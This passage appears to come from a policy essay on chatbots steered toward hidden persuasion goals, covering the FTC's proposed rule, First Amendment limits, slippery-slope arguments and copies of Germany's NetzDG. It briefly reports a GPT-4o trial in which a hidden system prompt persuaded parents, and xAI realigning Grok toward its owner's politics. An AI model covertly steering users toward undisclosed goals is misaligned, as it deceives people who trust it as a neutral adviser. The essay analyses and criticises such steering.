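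Suppose a company sells a family health app and advertises "answers you can trust". The chatbot's system prompt, like the one in the HPV trial with GPT-4o, tells it to persuade parents to vaccinate, and the company doesn't disclose this in the app.

The FTC's theory fits this app better than it fits most of the FTC's own examples. The company has made a promise about its answers. Parents would reasonably expect the chatbot to try its best on a medical question, and PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* reports that the FTC thinks people use AI with that expectation. The company chose the conclusion before any parent asked a question. The promise also probably affects what parents do. Sayyed thinks the FTC assumes such an effect too readily for AI in general, but even he accepts the assumption for claims about health.

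The general rule, as quoted in Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services*, covers steering towards "unexpected objectives", which a chatbot can do with true statements alone. The company would answer that it did not suppress accuracy, because everything the chatbot told parents was true. The proposal's title and the "historical injustices" example are both about distorted facts. Still, it seems right for the rule to cover true statements, because people listen differently to an adviser and an advocate, even when both tell them the same facts. Parents can't make that adjustment if they don't know which one they are talking to.

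The company could easily fix this by putting a sentence at the top of the chat explaining that the assistant encourages HPV vaccination. It would be in much more trouble if it described its AI to parents as neutral, as the screen in the GPT-4o trial did, because the FTC could then cite an explicit claim and wouldn't need to argue about implied ones. Section 5 is aimed at businesses, so the researchers would probably have nothing to fear, and neither would a health department that runs its own chatbot.

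A general chatbot that isn't designed to steer belief might correctly tell a parent that the HPV vaccine doesn't cause infertility. The theory shouldn't apply to its developer as long as the FTC agrees that the answer is accurate. But commissioners who distrusted vaccines could decide that the developer had trained the model to serve a public health agenda. The developer would then have to change a true answer, tell users that the answer served an ideology, or pay for a court case it would probably win.

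Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF warn that a future Commission could use the same authority against a model's treatment of vaccine safety, climate science or American history, and they say they would oppose that just as firmly. The FTC could therefore use this power both to expose a chatbot secretly built to change people's views on vaccines and to punish one that answers questions about vaccines accurately. Exposing the secret persuasion requires the FTC to establish only what the company told the chatbot to do and what it told the public, while punishing accurate answers requires it to rule on the science.

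### The objection that no neutral baseline exists

Some of the FTC's critics accept its starting point. Sayyed calls hidden objectives "a genuine consumer protection concern" and agrees that AI companies should not be exempt from the law on deception. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from a Washington think tank, argues that the integrity of AI systems becomes a consumer protection issue as Americans come to rely on them for medical, legal and financial guidance. People who pay for a chatbot, like customers for any other product, have an interest in knowing what it is designed to do.

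The main objection is that a chatbot has no "accurate" state to return to if its developer stops interfering. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF compare language models with other kinds of AI. A program that looks for tumours in scans can be accurate because doctors can establish which patients had tumours. Accuracy is harder to judge for a program that ranks job applicants, since people disagree about who the best applicant is. The groups call the idea incoherent for a language model as a whole. Individual statements can be true or false, but asking whether the model is accurate is like asking whether a search engine's ranking is accurate.

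In the strictest technical sense, a language model is accurate if it matches the patterns of its training text. That text contains plenty of errors and propaganda, so a model could be accurate in this sense but wrong about the world. Post-training then adds people's preferences. The groups quote David Rozado and Philip Tetlock, who argue that even a representative cross-section of society would pass on the prevailing assumptions of its time.

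Developers also make choices about tone. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the example of OpenAI reworking GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. OpenAI thought users would trust a less flattering model more. That was a judgment about how to speak to people, which no set of facts could have settled.

All this is a strong argument against any rule that requires developers to restore a neutral model, but it doesn't show that every kind of steering is equally acceptable. Readers can object to a lead story that an advertiser secretly paid for, even though no newspaper has a neutral front page. Similarly, the FTC could prove that a company told its chatbot to promote a vaccine, and it wouldn't first need to work out what a perfectly neutral chatbot would have told the parent.

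Sayyed proposes narrowing the policy so that the FTC acts only on things it can verify, such as whether a system consulted the sources the company named or followed a restriction it advertised. The FTC would not regulate the viewpoint of marriage advice or a draft persuasive essay, where many answers are defensible. He also wants the disclosure rule to apply to hidden objectives of any political leaning. The FTC's examples of wrongful steering all come from the left, and it exempts some safety refusals and cybersecurity limits without explaining why users would expect those but not the steering it objects to.

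The claim about what consumers expect is also weak. People who don't check a chatbot's answers clearly rely on them, but Sayyed points out that they may expect the system to balance accuracy with safety, legality and tone. The FTC itself concedes that pursuing several objectives at once is often consistent with what users expect. Companies also make different promises. The marketing that the FTC quotes describes xAI's Grok as "truth-seeking" and Anthropic's Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". The International Center for Law & Economics examined the major providers' claims and concluded that the FTC may lack a viable basis for enforcement. A case against one company over one specific promise, like the vaccine app's, would avoid most of these problems.

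### What the First Amendment allows

The critics rely on three Supreme Court decisions about how far the government can go in correcting private speech. In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the Court ruled that public schools could not make pupils salute the flag. It held that no official may "prescribe what shall be orthodox in politics, nationalism, religion, or other matters of opinion". The Court decided this during a war, when the government had about as good a reason to promote patriotism as it ever would.

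In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down the law that made it a crime for a man to falsely claim he had won the Medal of Honor. Fraud remains punishable, but the government can't ban false statements out of a general interest in truthful discussion. The FTC can therefore pursue a company that lies to sell its chatbot, but it can't make inaccuracy itself an offence.

The third decision, *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), concerned Florida and Texas laws limiting how social media companies could remove or rank posts. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts but explained that the First Amendment protects choosing and arranging other people's posts as a form of expression. It added that the government has no business trying "to ‘un-bias’ what it thinks biased". Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that a developer's choices in training a model deserve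 the same protection. They compare the FTC's proposal to an agency telling newspapers to carry a prominent warning if they put ideology ahead of accuracy.

*Moody* is the least certain of the three, because the Court did not decide whether AI outputs count as anyone's expression. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett treated the question as open when a language model, rather than a person, makes the choice. An instruction that a person has written into a system prompt looks more like human expression than an answer that surprised the developer. Arnold & Porter expect the FTC to reply that it is policing misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. That reply is strong for the vaccine app, with its false advertising, but much weaker for a company whose only promise is a slogan about a "thinking partner".

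The government can require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information, but it generally can't make them state a disputed opinion about themselves. A notice that a chatbot encourages HPV vaccination would probably qualify as factual. Requiring a company to say that it puts ideology ahead of accuracy is closer to making it state a disputed opinion, and the company may sincerely believe the statement is false.

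Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF suggest requirements they think courts are more likely to accept, such as standard fact sheets for models and publication of system prompts. A system prompt already exists, so publishing it doesn't force the company to take a position on anything. Executive Order 14319 already lets vendors disclose their ideological judgments this way. The groups also cite a 2026 study by Anna Neumann and colleagues, in which 89% of participants supported at least some openness about system prompts. Publishing the system prompt would have exposed the target in the GPT-4o trial, but it wouldn't reveal one a developer added through post-training.

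None of these decisions stops the government from speaking for itself. The First Amendment protects private speakers from the government but doesn't require officials to be neutral in their own messages. The CDC can tell parents that a vaccine is safe without giving equal space to people who disagree, and it could build a chatbot to do the same. A president could also have a chatbot that praises the administration's record, although other rules limit publicity that hides its official source.

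So whether a rule is constitutional depends on who is speaking and whether anyone has compelled them, and a good cause makes little difference. Sayyed cites *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided in March 2026, in which the Court was suspicious of viewpoint rules even when they governed what licensed professionals tell their clients in private. Congress might be able to require a short factual notice about vaccines, but a law requiring every chatbot to persuade its users to vaccinate would face much the same challenge as one requiring every chatbot to persuade them to be patriotic.

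## The argument that accepting health targets leads to ideological mandates

People who make the argument from precedent doubt that constitutional limits like these will last, in the United States or anywhere else. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People accept public-interest targets, such as confidence in a tested vaccine, because those targets serve the public.
2. Governments claim that their official ideology serves the public too.
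3. No stable line separates the two cases.
4. So accepting public-interest targets makes ideological mandates more likely, or harder to oppose.

### The logical version and the causal version

The argument has a logical version and a causal one. In the logical version, anyone who accepts a vaccine chatbot because it serves the public has accepted a principle that also covers a chatbot promoting patriotism, so they can't consistently object to the second chatbot. This could be true even if no government ever mandated such a chatbot. In the causal version, accepting vaccine chatbots makes a government more likely to mandate ideological ones. Critics could have an excellent reason for treating the two differently and this could still happen, because governments can ignore critics.

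The legal scholar Frederick Schauer drew a similar distinction in his 1985 article "Slippery Slopes". Mayo's *The Role Of Slippery Slope Arguments In Public Policy Debates* sets out and amends his account. According to Schauer, someone making a true slippery slope argument concedes that the step under discussion is fine in itself but predicts that it will make a different, objectionable step more likely. An argument from "excess breadth" objects that a principle already covers too much. For example, if a court banned the publication of plans for a hydrogen bomb because they might endanger the public, the same reason would apply to an article arguing against seat belts without being extended.

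The logical version of this argument is an argument from excess breadth. *Slippery Slope Arguments*, a survey of the philosophical literature, points out that if two cases are morally alike, one can conclude either that both are acceptable or that both are wrong. The logical version therefore can't justify a mandate, because someone who is sure that a party-line chatbot is wrong would have to give up the vaccine chatbot rather than accept the party line.

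Accepting health targets can embarrass people who oppose ideological mandates, though. A Chinese official might ask an American researcher why persuading parents about HPV vaccination is a public service but persuading students about socialism is propaganda. If the researcher can only answer that vaccination serves the public, the official will say the same of socialism. A researcher has a much stronger answer if parents were free to close the chatbot and use another one.

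Schauer also describes arguments from "added authority", which are about who gets to decide. A parent might like the vaccine message and still not want the government to choose which beliefs chatbots spread. Schauer distinguishes these arguments from slippery slopes, but Mayo thinks most of them are slippery slopes, since people usually object to someone having authority because they fear how that person will use it later. Mayo seems right in this case, because few people would worry about an agency's authority if everyone knew it would only promote tested vaccines.

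The causal version of the argument needs evidence. Schauer thought that people often exaggerate slippery slopes, and in a passage quoted by The Incidental Economist he wrote that anyone predicting one "must be expected to provide the necessary empirical support". *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) provides a way to look for that evidence. Volokh, also a legal scholar, defines a slippery slope as any case in which a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that other people will make a decision you oppose.

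The words "other people" matter because those who accept vaccine chatbots today may not be the ones who decide about mandates in ten years. This answers the obvious objection that we can accept the chatbots now and refuse mandates later.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is too simple. People who approve of a vaccine chatbot usually have more specific reasons than public benefit. They may think that the vaccine works, that parents already want to protect their children, or that nobody has to use the chatbot. None of these reasons applies to a law that makes every company promote the ruling party.

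But the public may not remember the specific reasons. Volokh gives the example of a 1979 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled that police didn't need a warrant to record the numbers a person dialled. One of its three main reasons was that customers knew phone companies kept such records, partly because long-distance calls appeared on their bills. In 2001, when Congress considered whether to let the government track people's internet use, both sides argued about how similar this was to the phone case. They had largely forgotten the reason based on what customers knew, which didn't fit the internet. In the same way, people might one day remember only that experts thought it was fine for chatbots to change beliefs for the public good.

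Governments do make the claim in the second premise, as China and Russia have in defending their chatbot rules. A critic can reply that such claims are easy to make, and that these governments would make them even if nobody had built a vaccine chatbot. This is a good reply to the causal version of the argument, because the vaccine chatbot adds nothing if officials would have given the same justification without it. It could still matter where officials have to persuade a sceptical court or public, because an example people already trust would help them do so.

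One reading of the third premise, that no stable line exists, is that there is no real difference between health information and indoctrination. That doesn't follow from a blurred boundary. A speed limit of 28 or 32 miles an hour might save as many lives as one of 30, but this doesn't make it safe to drive at 100. Deciding where health information becomes indoctrination may involve some equally arbitrary choices, but the clear cases would still be clear.

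Or the premise may mean that people won't keep to the line, even if it is a good one. In *Little Brother Is Watching You*, the economists Rizzo and Whitman (2009) argue that whether people keep to it depends partly on how they describe the cases. They were criticising "nudges", the mild interventions that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein recommend to help people make better choices. Thaler and Sunstein had arranged policies by how hard it is to opt out, with a cafeteria that puts fruit before cake at one end of the scale and a law requiring motorcycle helmets towards the other. Rizzo and Whitman object that this scale leaves out who makes opting out hard. If you also consider whether the state is forcing anyone, the cafeteria and the helmet law are no longer on the same scale.

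If people judge which beliefs chatbots should promote only by how much good each belief does, a government can argue for patriotism as well as vaccination, and can claim that patriotism does more good. But permitting a vaccine chatbot differs greatly from compelling every chatbot to promote official values if people also consider whether companies may refuse and whether users can go elsewhere.

This gap is the best reply to the third premise, but a government could cross it for the sake of health by requiring every chatbot to encourage vaccination. The next government would then need to change only the subject of the requirement. The argument from precedent is therefore much stronger against compulsory health targets than against voluntary ones. The same pattern appears in how one step might cause another.

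### Lower costs

The clearest of the several mechanisms Volokh describes doesn't require anyone to change their mind. In an invented example, a city is considering street cameras to fight crime. 60% of voters like cameras with face recognition, 20% want cameras only without it, and 20% want no cameras. But 30% of the people in each of the first two groups think cameras cost too much. Cameras with face recognition would therefore get only 42% of the vote, while ordinary cameras would get 56% and pass. Once the city has paid for the cameras, adding face recognition costs almost nothing, so all 60% vote for it, and the voters who wanted only ordinary cameras have helped bring about the result they liked least.

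Ball and Hackemann make the strongest case that censoring chatbots is becoming easier in this way. They write about alignment, the methods developers use to make a model behave as intended, which work whatever the intention is. A better filter for requests about bombs can also be a better filter for criticism of a president, and a developer who can train a model to follow a written list of ethical principles can replace the list with a party programme. China's internet regulator reportedly has companies prepare between 5,000 and 10,000 prompts that a model must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. To train models to refuse these prompts, the companies use the same methods that other developers use to prevent serious harm.

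One country's censorship can also affect users in other countries. Ball and Hackemann note that a company that wants to sell in a country with strict rules may find it cheaper to apply those rules to everyone than to maintain separate versions of its model.

Ball and Hackemann's argument is convincing about alignment in general, but health targets contribute very little to the problem. Developers would have built alignment methods anyway, to make chatbots useful and to stop them from helping criminals. Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue, partly because of reported suicides linked to badly aligned chatbots. If every health agency gave up persuasive chatbots, a censor would still have the same tools. A ministry also wouldn't need help to write a system prompt like the one in the vaccine trial with GPT-4o. As Ball and Hackemann acknowledge, governments can also simply ban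 foreign models, as China has done.

A health programme could still make an ideological mandate easier to impose by giving the government the means to run one. Volokh suggests asking what information, tools, experience and legal power a policy would provide. A university's vaccine chatbot gives the government almost none of these. But a law requiring every company's chatbot to answer health questions using a ministry-approved library would give the ministry a list of companies, a channel into all their chatbots, staff who knew how to run it, and the power to punish any company that refused. Adding a library of approved history would then take little work, which makes such a law the closest equivalent to having the cameras already on the lamp posts.

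### Changed attitudes

People often treat the law as evidence of what is right. Volokh gives the example of someone who knows nothing about peyote but assumes it is dangerous because it is illegal. This is reasonable for a busy person, but it means that accepting one policy can make people more willing to accept another that seems to rest on the same principle. Volokh expects this to happen most when people have no strong opinion, the subject seems complicated, and they trust the institution that made the decision. AI is complicated, and many people probably have no settled view about who should decide what chatbots say.

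*Slippery Slope Arguments* describes an experiment by Corner, Hahn and Oaksford that supports part of this argument. Participants judged whether a region had enough wild animal species to be classed as an area of outstanding natural beauty. After learning that a region with a similar number had been given that status, a significant number of those who had said no changed their answer to yes. People who have classed a vaccine chatbot as public information might likewise be quicker to class a similar chatbot the same way.

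The word "similar" limits this argument. Most people in a democracy would see little resemblance between advice about a vaccine and the Chinese Communist Party's account of Tiananmen Square. They might see more resemblance between a chatbot that builds confidence in vaccines and one that builds confidence in official economic statistics. If attitudes do shift, people will probably first become more accepting of targets that involve trust in the authorities, such as confidence in those statistics.

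Whether a proposal seems moderate also depends on the alternatives. In one experiment that Volokh cites, people split evenly between a cheap camera and a mid-priced one. When the researchers added an expensive camera, people preferred the mid-priced one to the cheap one by more than two and a half to one. A proposal to make chatbots promote "civic values" looks extreme while the law does not require them to promote anything. If the law already required them to promote vaccination, adding "civic values" might look like a compromise between the existing rule and full censorship.

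Accepting health chatbots could make people more willing to accept ideological mandates, but this risk matters mainly in democracies, where governments need public approval. The Chinese government didn't have to wait for voters to get used to vaccine chatbots before imposing ideological requirements. In democracies, opponents of a mandate can also campaign against it and go to court.

### Small steps

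Voters and journalists have limited time, so they may ignore a series of small changes that they would have opposed if proposed all at once. A health agency might begin with its own vaccine chatbot, then buy only chatbots that encourage vaccination, then require all chatbots to show a vaccine notice, then require them to persuade users to get vaccinated. At each stage, people would compare the proposal with the latest rule rather than the original one.

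*Slippery Slope Arguments* retells a story about the forger Han van Meegeren that shows how this can mislead even experts. They accepted his increasingly poor forgeries of Vermeer because they compared each new one with a group of paintings that included his earlier fakes. They saw how bad the latest forgeries were only when they compared them with real Vermeers.

Small steps can also lead health messaging itself away from accuracy. Rizzo and Whitman discuss a proposal to make companies tell consumers true but frightening stories about dangerous products, so that people take the risks seriously. Nobody can say exactly how frightening the stories should be. If the aim is the right amount of fear and the truth doesn't produce it, that aim becomes a reason to withhold information or even to lie. Similarly, a team that judges its vaccine chatbot only by uptake might start with balanced answers,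 then lead with the most moving cases of cancer, then stop mentioning rare side effects. The team wouldn't have adopted an ideology, but it would have lost the accuracy that made its chatbot easier to defend than propaganda.

In Cato Unbound (2010), Thaler dismissed this kind of worry, joking that Whitman and Rizzo suffered from "nudgephobia", the fear of being gently nudged down a slope while standing on flat ground. He has a point about voluntary vaccine chatbots. A vote, publicity and probably a lawsuit would normally come between a chatbot that a parent can close and a law that binds every company. Mayo would hardly call that a slippery slope, which needs intermediate cases.

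In some intermediate cases, officials can extend a rule by themselves, as they can under Russia's law on official status for models. A health rule with an expandable list of approved subjects would carry the same risk.

### Political power

A policy can also change who has the power to stop the next one. In Volokh's example, if registering a gun is enough trouble to put people off owning one, there will eventually be fewer gun owners to vote against confiscation. Rizzo and Whitman add that interest groups push policies further when they stand to gain, as milk producers might from restrictions on soft drinks. A company that sold persuasive chatbots to the health ministry would have good reason to offer them to the education ministry too.

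Chatbots can also change the balance of power by changing what voters think of the government, as the Hong Kong course on COVID-19 vaccines seems to have done. If a programme did this to millions of people, fewer might object to the next programme. But the evidence so far is one uncertain result about one kind of trust.

A government chatbot that tried to change people's minds about vaccines might also make an ideological mandate less likely, if it annoyed enough people. Those who distrust vaccines would resent it, and many of them would then oppose any official control of chatbots.

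A compulsory health target creates a further problem when governments change. Volokh describes voters who dislike a halfway position more than either extreme. In his hypothetical example, only 50% would support moving directly from no school vouchers to vouchers for all private schools, including religious ones, which isn't enough to change the law. But 60% would support vouchers for secular private schools. Once those exist, 60% would support extending them to religious schools, because some people who wanted no vouchers would rather include religious schools than exclude them.

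A conservative who wants the state to stay out of chatbots might still support adding patriotism to a law that already requires chatbots to promote public health, because the state should speak for conservatives too. Voluntary vaccine chatbots give such voters much less reason to seek a mandate of their own, since anyone can build a rival chatbot.

### Legal precedent

The argument applies most literally in court, where judges are supposed to treat like cases alike and give reasons. Later judges may apply those reasons to cases the original judges never considered. *Precedent Slippery Slopes* (2023) notes that several writers who study legal precedent think slippery slope arguments can be strong in law, although people often dismiss them as fallacies elsewhere. This is partly because legal rules often have vague boundaries, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judicial-Judicial Small Change Tolerance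 Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent* points out, so a court can extend a rule a little at a time.

A legal precedent requires a court decision, and no court rules on anything when researchers test a vaccine chatbot. An American agency that runs its own chatbot relies on the government's freedom to choose its own message, which doesn't include the power to dictate what others say. The dangerous case would be a judgment upholding a law that required all chatbots to promote vaccination. If the court reasoned that the state may require AI to spread beliefs that benefit the public, a later government could cite that reasoning to defend mandating almost any ideology.

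The court could rule on narrower grounds, perhaps that the state may require brief, factual notices about serious diseases. That would help, but Volokh warns that later judges may like the general principle and drop the limit. They might see no good reason to make chatbots carry facts about disease but not facts about national history.

Volokh points out that a constitutional right can make people more willing to accept modest regulation, because they trust the courts to block the extreme version. An American who relies on the First Amendment to prevent an ideological mandate can worry less about supporting a health agency's chatbot than someone in a country where courts rarely rule against the government.

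### If companies steer anyway

Another reply to the argument from precedent is that someone will set belief targets whatever health agencies do, as xAI did with its chatbot Grok. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" Grok's answers on subjects such as birth rates, left-wing violence and non-binary genders. Ball and Hackemann write that the company then realigned Grok to promote his political agenda, including claims about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. Some of the changes also led Grok to praise Hitler and deny the number of people killed in the Holocaust.

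Musk didn't need a vaccine chatbot as a precedent, because he owned the company and disagreed with Grok's answers. If health agencies gave up their targets, owners like Musk would keep theirs, so chatbots overall would be no more neutral. Anyone arguing that politicians or the public have got used to chatbots with an agenda can already cite Grok, so a vaccine chatbot would have less additional effect.

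This reply doesn't show that public-interest targets are harmless. Grok is evidence of what an owner may do with a product that people can stop using, but it is little evidence of what a government may do. A health agency also has a kind of authority that Musk lacks, so many people who would never treat Grok as a model for public policy might treat a respected agency as one.

Complaints about steering by companies can also lead to government rules, as with the Trump administration's order on "woke AI". A government that distrusted vaccines could make the same complaint about a vaccine chatbot and demand "balance". The government's hostility to the chatbot, rather than anyone's acceptance of its principle, would then have helped to cause official control. The complaint would be much easier to believe if the chatbot's instructions were hidden.

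### When the benefit is worth the risk

The causal version leads to a simple rule: accept a public-interest target if its benefit is greater than the added probability of a mandate multiplied by the harm the mandate would do. In symbols, accept it if

B > (p₁ − p₀) × H

B is the benefit compared with the best alternative, such as a good leaflet. H is the harm of a mandate, p₁ is the probability of a mandate if people accept the target, and p₀ is the probability if they don't. Only the difference between the two probabilities counts. If a mandate has a 5% chance of happening anyway and a vaccine chatbot raises this to 5.1%, the chatbot is responsible for only the added 0.1 percentage points.

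All the numbers in this table are invented, and benefit and harm are in the same arbitrary units:

| Case | Benefit | Added probability (percentage points) | Harm of a mandate | Expected added harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimates | 3 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 1 | Accept |
| Half the benefit | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 1 | Accept |
| Twice the harm | 3 | 0.1 | 2,000 | 2 | Accept |
| Ten times the added probability | 3 | 1 | 1,000 | 10 | Reject |
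| No added probability | 3 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | Accept |

With the starting estimates, the decision changes when the added probability of a mandate reaches 0.3 percentage points. Multiplying the harm by ten would have the same effect as multiplying the added probability by ten, so either could decide the result. But most people who disagree about vaccine chatbots agree that a mandate would be very harmful. They disagree about whether the chatbots would make one more likely, and their estimates could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. The added probability might also be zero, or negative if the chatbots caused a backlash, and then it wouldn't matter how harmful a mandate would be.

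There are good reasons to think that accepting a voluntary vaccine chatbot adds almost nothing to the risk of ideological mandates. The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, points out that one policy can follow another because both have the same causes, without the first causing the second. A government that wants to control information may promote its own health advice and also censor its critics. Refusing the health advice would not change its desire for control. Historical evidence is needed to settle whether any repressive government has followed a democratic example, but none of Volokh's mechanisms gives a strong reason to expect a chatbot that nobody has to offer or use to set one.

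The benefit can also be close to zero. In the trials so far, leaflets have done about as well as persuasive chatbots, so even a tiny added risk could justify rejecting a chatbot that offers nothing more. A chatbot that reached parents who never read leaflets would be easier to justify.

Making the encouragement compulsory changes the result. Suppose a law requiring every chatbot to encourage vaccination doubled the benefit to 6 but raised the chance of an ideological mandate by 2 percentage points. The expected harm would be 20, well above the benefit. These numbers are invented too, but the added probability should be much higher than for a voluntary chatbot, because the law would give the government machinery, a legal precedent and a rule that later governments could extend.

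It also matters who proposes the law. Volokh defends being suspicious of a modest proposal if its supporters are known to want something more extreme, a rule of thumb that looks like a fallacy. A voter can't easily estimate p₁, but can find out whether the minister who wants chatbots to promote vaccines has also tried to punish newspapers for criticising the government.

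## Whether repressive governments have copied democratic speech rules

Laws about chatbots are too new to show whether repressive governments copy them from democracies, but laws about social media are older. A 2017 German law is the most likely example of a well-intended democratic rule that helped censorship spread, if any has. Officials in Russia, Venezuela and Turkey cited it when they set out to tighten control over online posts.

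### Germany's Network Enforcement Act

Germany's parliament passed the Network Enforcement Act, usually called NetzDG, on 30 June 2017. Hate speech had spread online after the refugee crisis of 2015, and the government thought a voluntary agreement with social media companies had failed. The law applied to platforms with more than two million registered users in Germany. After a complaint, a platform had to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours and other illegal posts usually within a week. Companies that didn't comply risked fines of up to €50 million.

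The law defined illegal content using 22 provisions of the criminal code, ranging from threats of violence to insults. Human Rights Watch objected in February 2018 that companies facing large fines had little reason to leave a doubtful post up, and that users had no way under the law to appeal to a court. It also warned of a "domino effect", since Russia, Singapore and the Philippines were already citing the law as a good example.

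NetzDG is only a partial parallel to a public-interest target, because it didn't require platforms to persuade anyone. But it compelled every large platform to act, which gives other governments much more to copy than a vaccine chatbot that no one is required to offer.

### Counting the imitators

In *The Digital Berlin Wall*, a report for the Danish think tank Justitia, Mchangama and Fiss (2019) counted at least 13 countries, plus the European Union, that had adopted or proposed rules broadly similar to Germany's Network Enforcement Act. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, classed the internet or press in five of these countries as "not free", in five as "partly free" and in three as "free".

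To judge similarity, Mchangama and Fiss compared how quickly platforms had to remove content, what triggered the duty, who could order a removal, and whether platforms had to act without official notice. They also recorded whether anyone had mentioned NetzDG in the proposal or the debate. Six of their cases show how much the rules varied:

| Country | Deadline for removal | What triggers removal | German law cited? |
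|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 24 hours | Anyone's complaint | Yes |
| Venezuela | 6 hours | Publication itself | Yes |
| Malaysia | Not specified | A court order, or the platform's own knowledge | Yes |
| Singapore | Not specified | A minister's order | Yes |
| Vietnam | 24 hours | A minister's order | No |
| Kenya | 24 hours | Anyone's complaint | No |

Nine of the 13 countries explicitly cited the German law, as did the EU. The exceptions were Australia, India, Kenya and Vietnam. It is doubtful that Kenya copied the law, because its guidelines took effect on 1 July 2017, the day after the German parliament voted. Kenyan officials could have read the German bill, but they may just as well have acted out of worry about their own election that August.

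A year later, Mchangama and Alkiviadou's update of *The Digital Berlin Wall* (2020) raised the total to 25 countries plus the EU. They classed 14 of these 26 as explicitly referring to NetzDG. Nigeria and Cambodia had an indirect link because they had drawn on Singapore's law, which followed a government paper that mentioned Germany's. The other ten resembled NetzDG but had no other known connection to it.

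Some of the resemblances are slight. Egypt counts as an imitator although its law gives platforms no deadline for removing content. Cambodia also counts, although it began work on its law in 2010, before Germany passed its own. The coding is also inconsistent in places. The text includes Austria among the countries that explicitly referred to the German law, but the table marks it as having made no such reference. So 25 is a poor estimate of how many countries copied Germany. The explicit references are better evidence, but they show only that officials knew about the law and found it useful to mention.

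### What officials borrowed

Russia's bill of July 2017 looks most like copying. Its drafters cited NetzDG and used the same 24-hour deadline and threshold of two million registered users, although Russia has a much larger population than Germany. Reporters Without Borders called it a "copy-and-paste". The bill passed its first reading in April 2018, according to Index on Censorship's *Censorship gone viral* (2018).

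Officials in other countries misdescribed the German law when they cited it. When Malaysia passed its Anti-Fake News Act in April 2018, the communications minister said that Germany had "its own anti-fake news law", but the German law, NetzDG, has no general ban on false news. In Venezuela, a senior politician argued for the six-hour rule by claiming that the German approach had already reduced hate online. Venezuela passed its law in November 2017, when platforms in Germany were still in a transition period that ran until January. These officials seem to have cited Germany more for its good reputation than for the content of its rules.

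Turkey borrowed from Germany's NetzDG for its social media law of July 2020, but it also had a domestic motive. A government spokesperson said that "we looked at Germany as our starting point". EFF (2020) reports that the government introduced the bill after a series of allegedly insulting tweets about President Erdoğan's daughter and son-in-law. The bill also let courts slow a platform's traffic by up to 90% if the platform failed to appoint a local representative, a penalty that NetzDG doesn't contain.

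### Whether the German law made a difference

Many of these governments were censoring the internet long before 2017. Turkey had blocked several hundred thousand websites by the time it passed its law. Chesterman (2025), in *Lawful but Awful*, traced national laws on false information online back to 1995 and found that poorer, less free countries adopted the earliest ones. Eritrea and Russia adopted theirs in 1996, and Azerbaijan and Egypt followed later in the decade. The number of these laws is now growing fastest in Western countries, so democracies mostly joined this trend late.

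NetzDG could still have contributed a method. The early laws mainly threatened writers and publishers, while the German law required platforms to remove content by a deadline. This is useful to a government because it can put pressure on a few large companies instead of pursuing millions of users. Mchangama and Fiss accept that several of the countries might have tightened their rules anyway, but think NetzDG gave them a basic model and a justification.

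Later academic work leans towards domestic causes. *The Global Spread of Misinformation Laws* (Bradshaw, Lim and Haque, 2025) found that 80 countries passed or amended laws against misinformation between 2010 and 2022, 75 of them since 2016. It also reviewed 57 studies of why such laws spread and their effects. Twenty-six pointed to scandals about harm on social media, 25 to governments' desire to control information, 15 to politicians and media popularising the term "fake news", and 9 to Western influence.

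These numbers show what researchers wrote about, not how much each cause mattered. Most studies in this field cover one country or region, where local causes are easier to see than foreign ones. Bradshaw and colleagues themselves think Western influence was important. Their examples include Kyrgyzstan, which cited British, French and German measures to support its own law on "manipulating information".

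*When Do Nondemocracies Legalize Online Information Control?* (Su, 2025) uses data from many countries over time to study when undemocratic governments pass restrictive internet laws. Su argues that they pass them mainly to discourage opponents from organising and to make everyone else more careful about what they say. A government with that aim has a reason to pass such laws whatever Germany does.

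Research on laws that restrict campaign groups and charities suggests that when repressive governments copy laws, they often copy their neighbours'. According to a summary on Poliscidata, a site for teaching political analysis, one study found that imitation within a region strongly predicted which countries adopted these restrictions. Some laws in the Middle East and Africa repeated each other's provisions almost word for word. Speech laws may spread in a similar way. The Nigerian senator behind a 2019 bill on internet falsehoods was accused of plagiarising Singapore's law, not Germany's.

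A borrowed justification can still have some effect. Bradshaw and colleagues note that even authoritarian governments have to justify controlling information, especially if they hold elections, because ruling by force alone may eventually backfire. Citing Germany may have helped a bill pass faster or made it awkward for European governments to complain, though nobody has measured either effect. Counting every citation as a cause would be too generous to Germany's critics. The safest estimate is that NetzDG changed how some repressive governments censored, and how they defended it, more than whether they did it.

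Germany's NetzDG probably influenced democracies more than repressive governments. France's 2019 bill against online hate mentioned the law in its preface. Austria told the European Commission in 2020 that it wanted to legislate quickly, "based on the experience of the German and French initiatives". Britain and the EU also cited the German law in their plans. These governments had less of a habit of policing online speech, and none had been jailing bloggers, so it is more plausible that a neighbour's example changed what they did.

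### Laws against false health information

Pandemic laws are a closer parallel because governments justified them on the same grounds as a vaccine chatbot, that false beliefs about disease can kill people. In *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026) counted 12 measures worldwide on false or harmful online information that addressed public health by 2019, 36 by 2020 and 89 by 2025. These cumulative totals include drafts, guidelines and expired rules. Bradshaw and colleagues list 17 countries that passed laws specifically about COVID-19 misinformation in 2020, including South Africa, Romania, Tajikistan and the United Arab Emirates.

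In March 2020, Hungary's parliament made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to spread false or distorted claims that could obstruct efforts to protect the public during an emergency. The offence covered any declared emergency, not only a pandemic, and had no end date. That May, police detained a man who had written on Facebook about hospital beds being emptied in his town, then released him without charge. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán dismissed opponents' and the EU's criticism of his pandemic law as "fake news".

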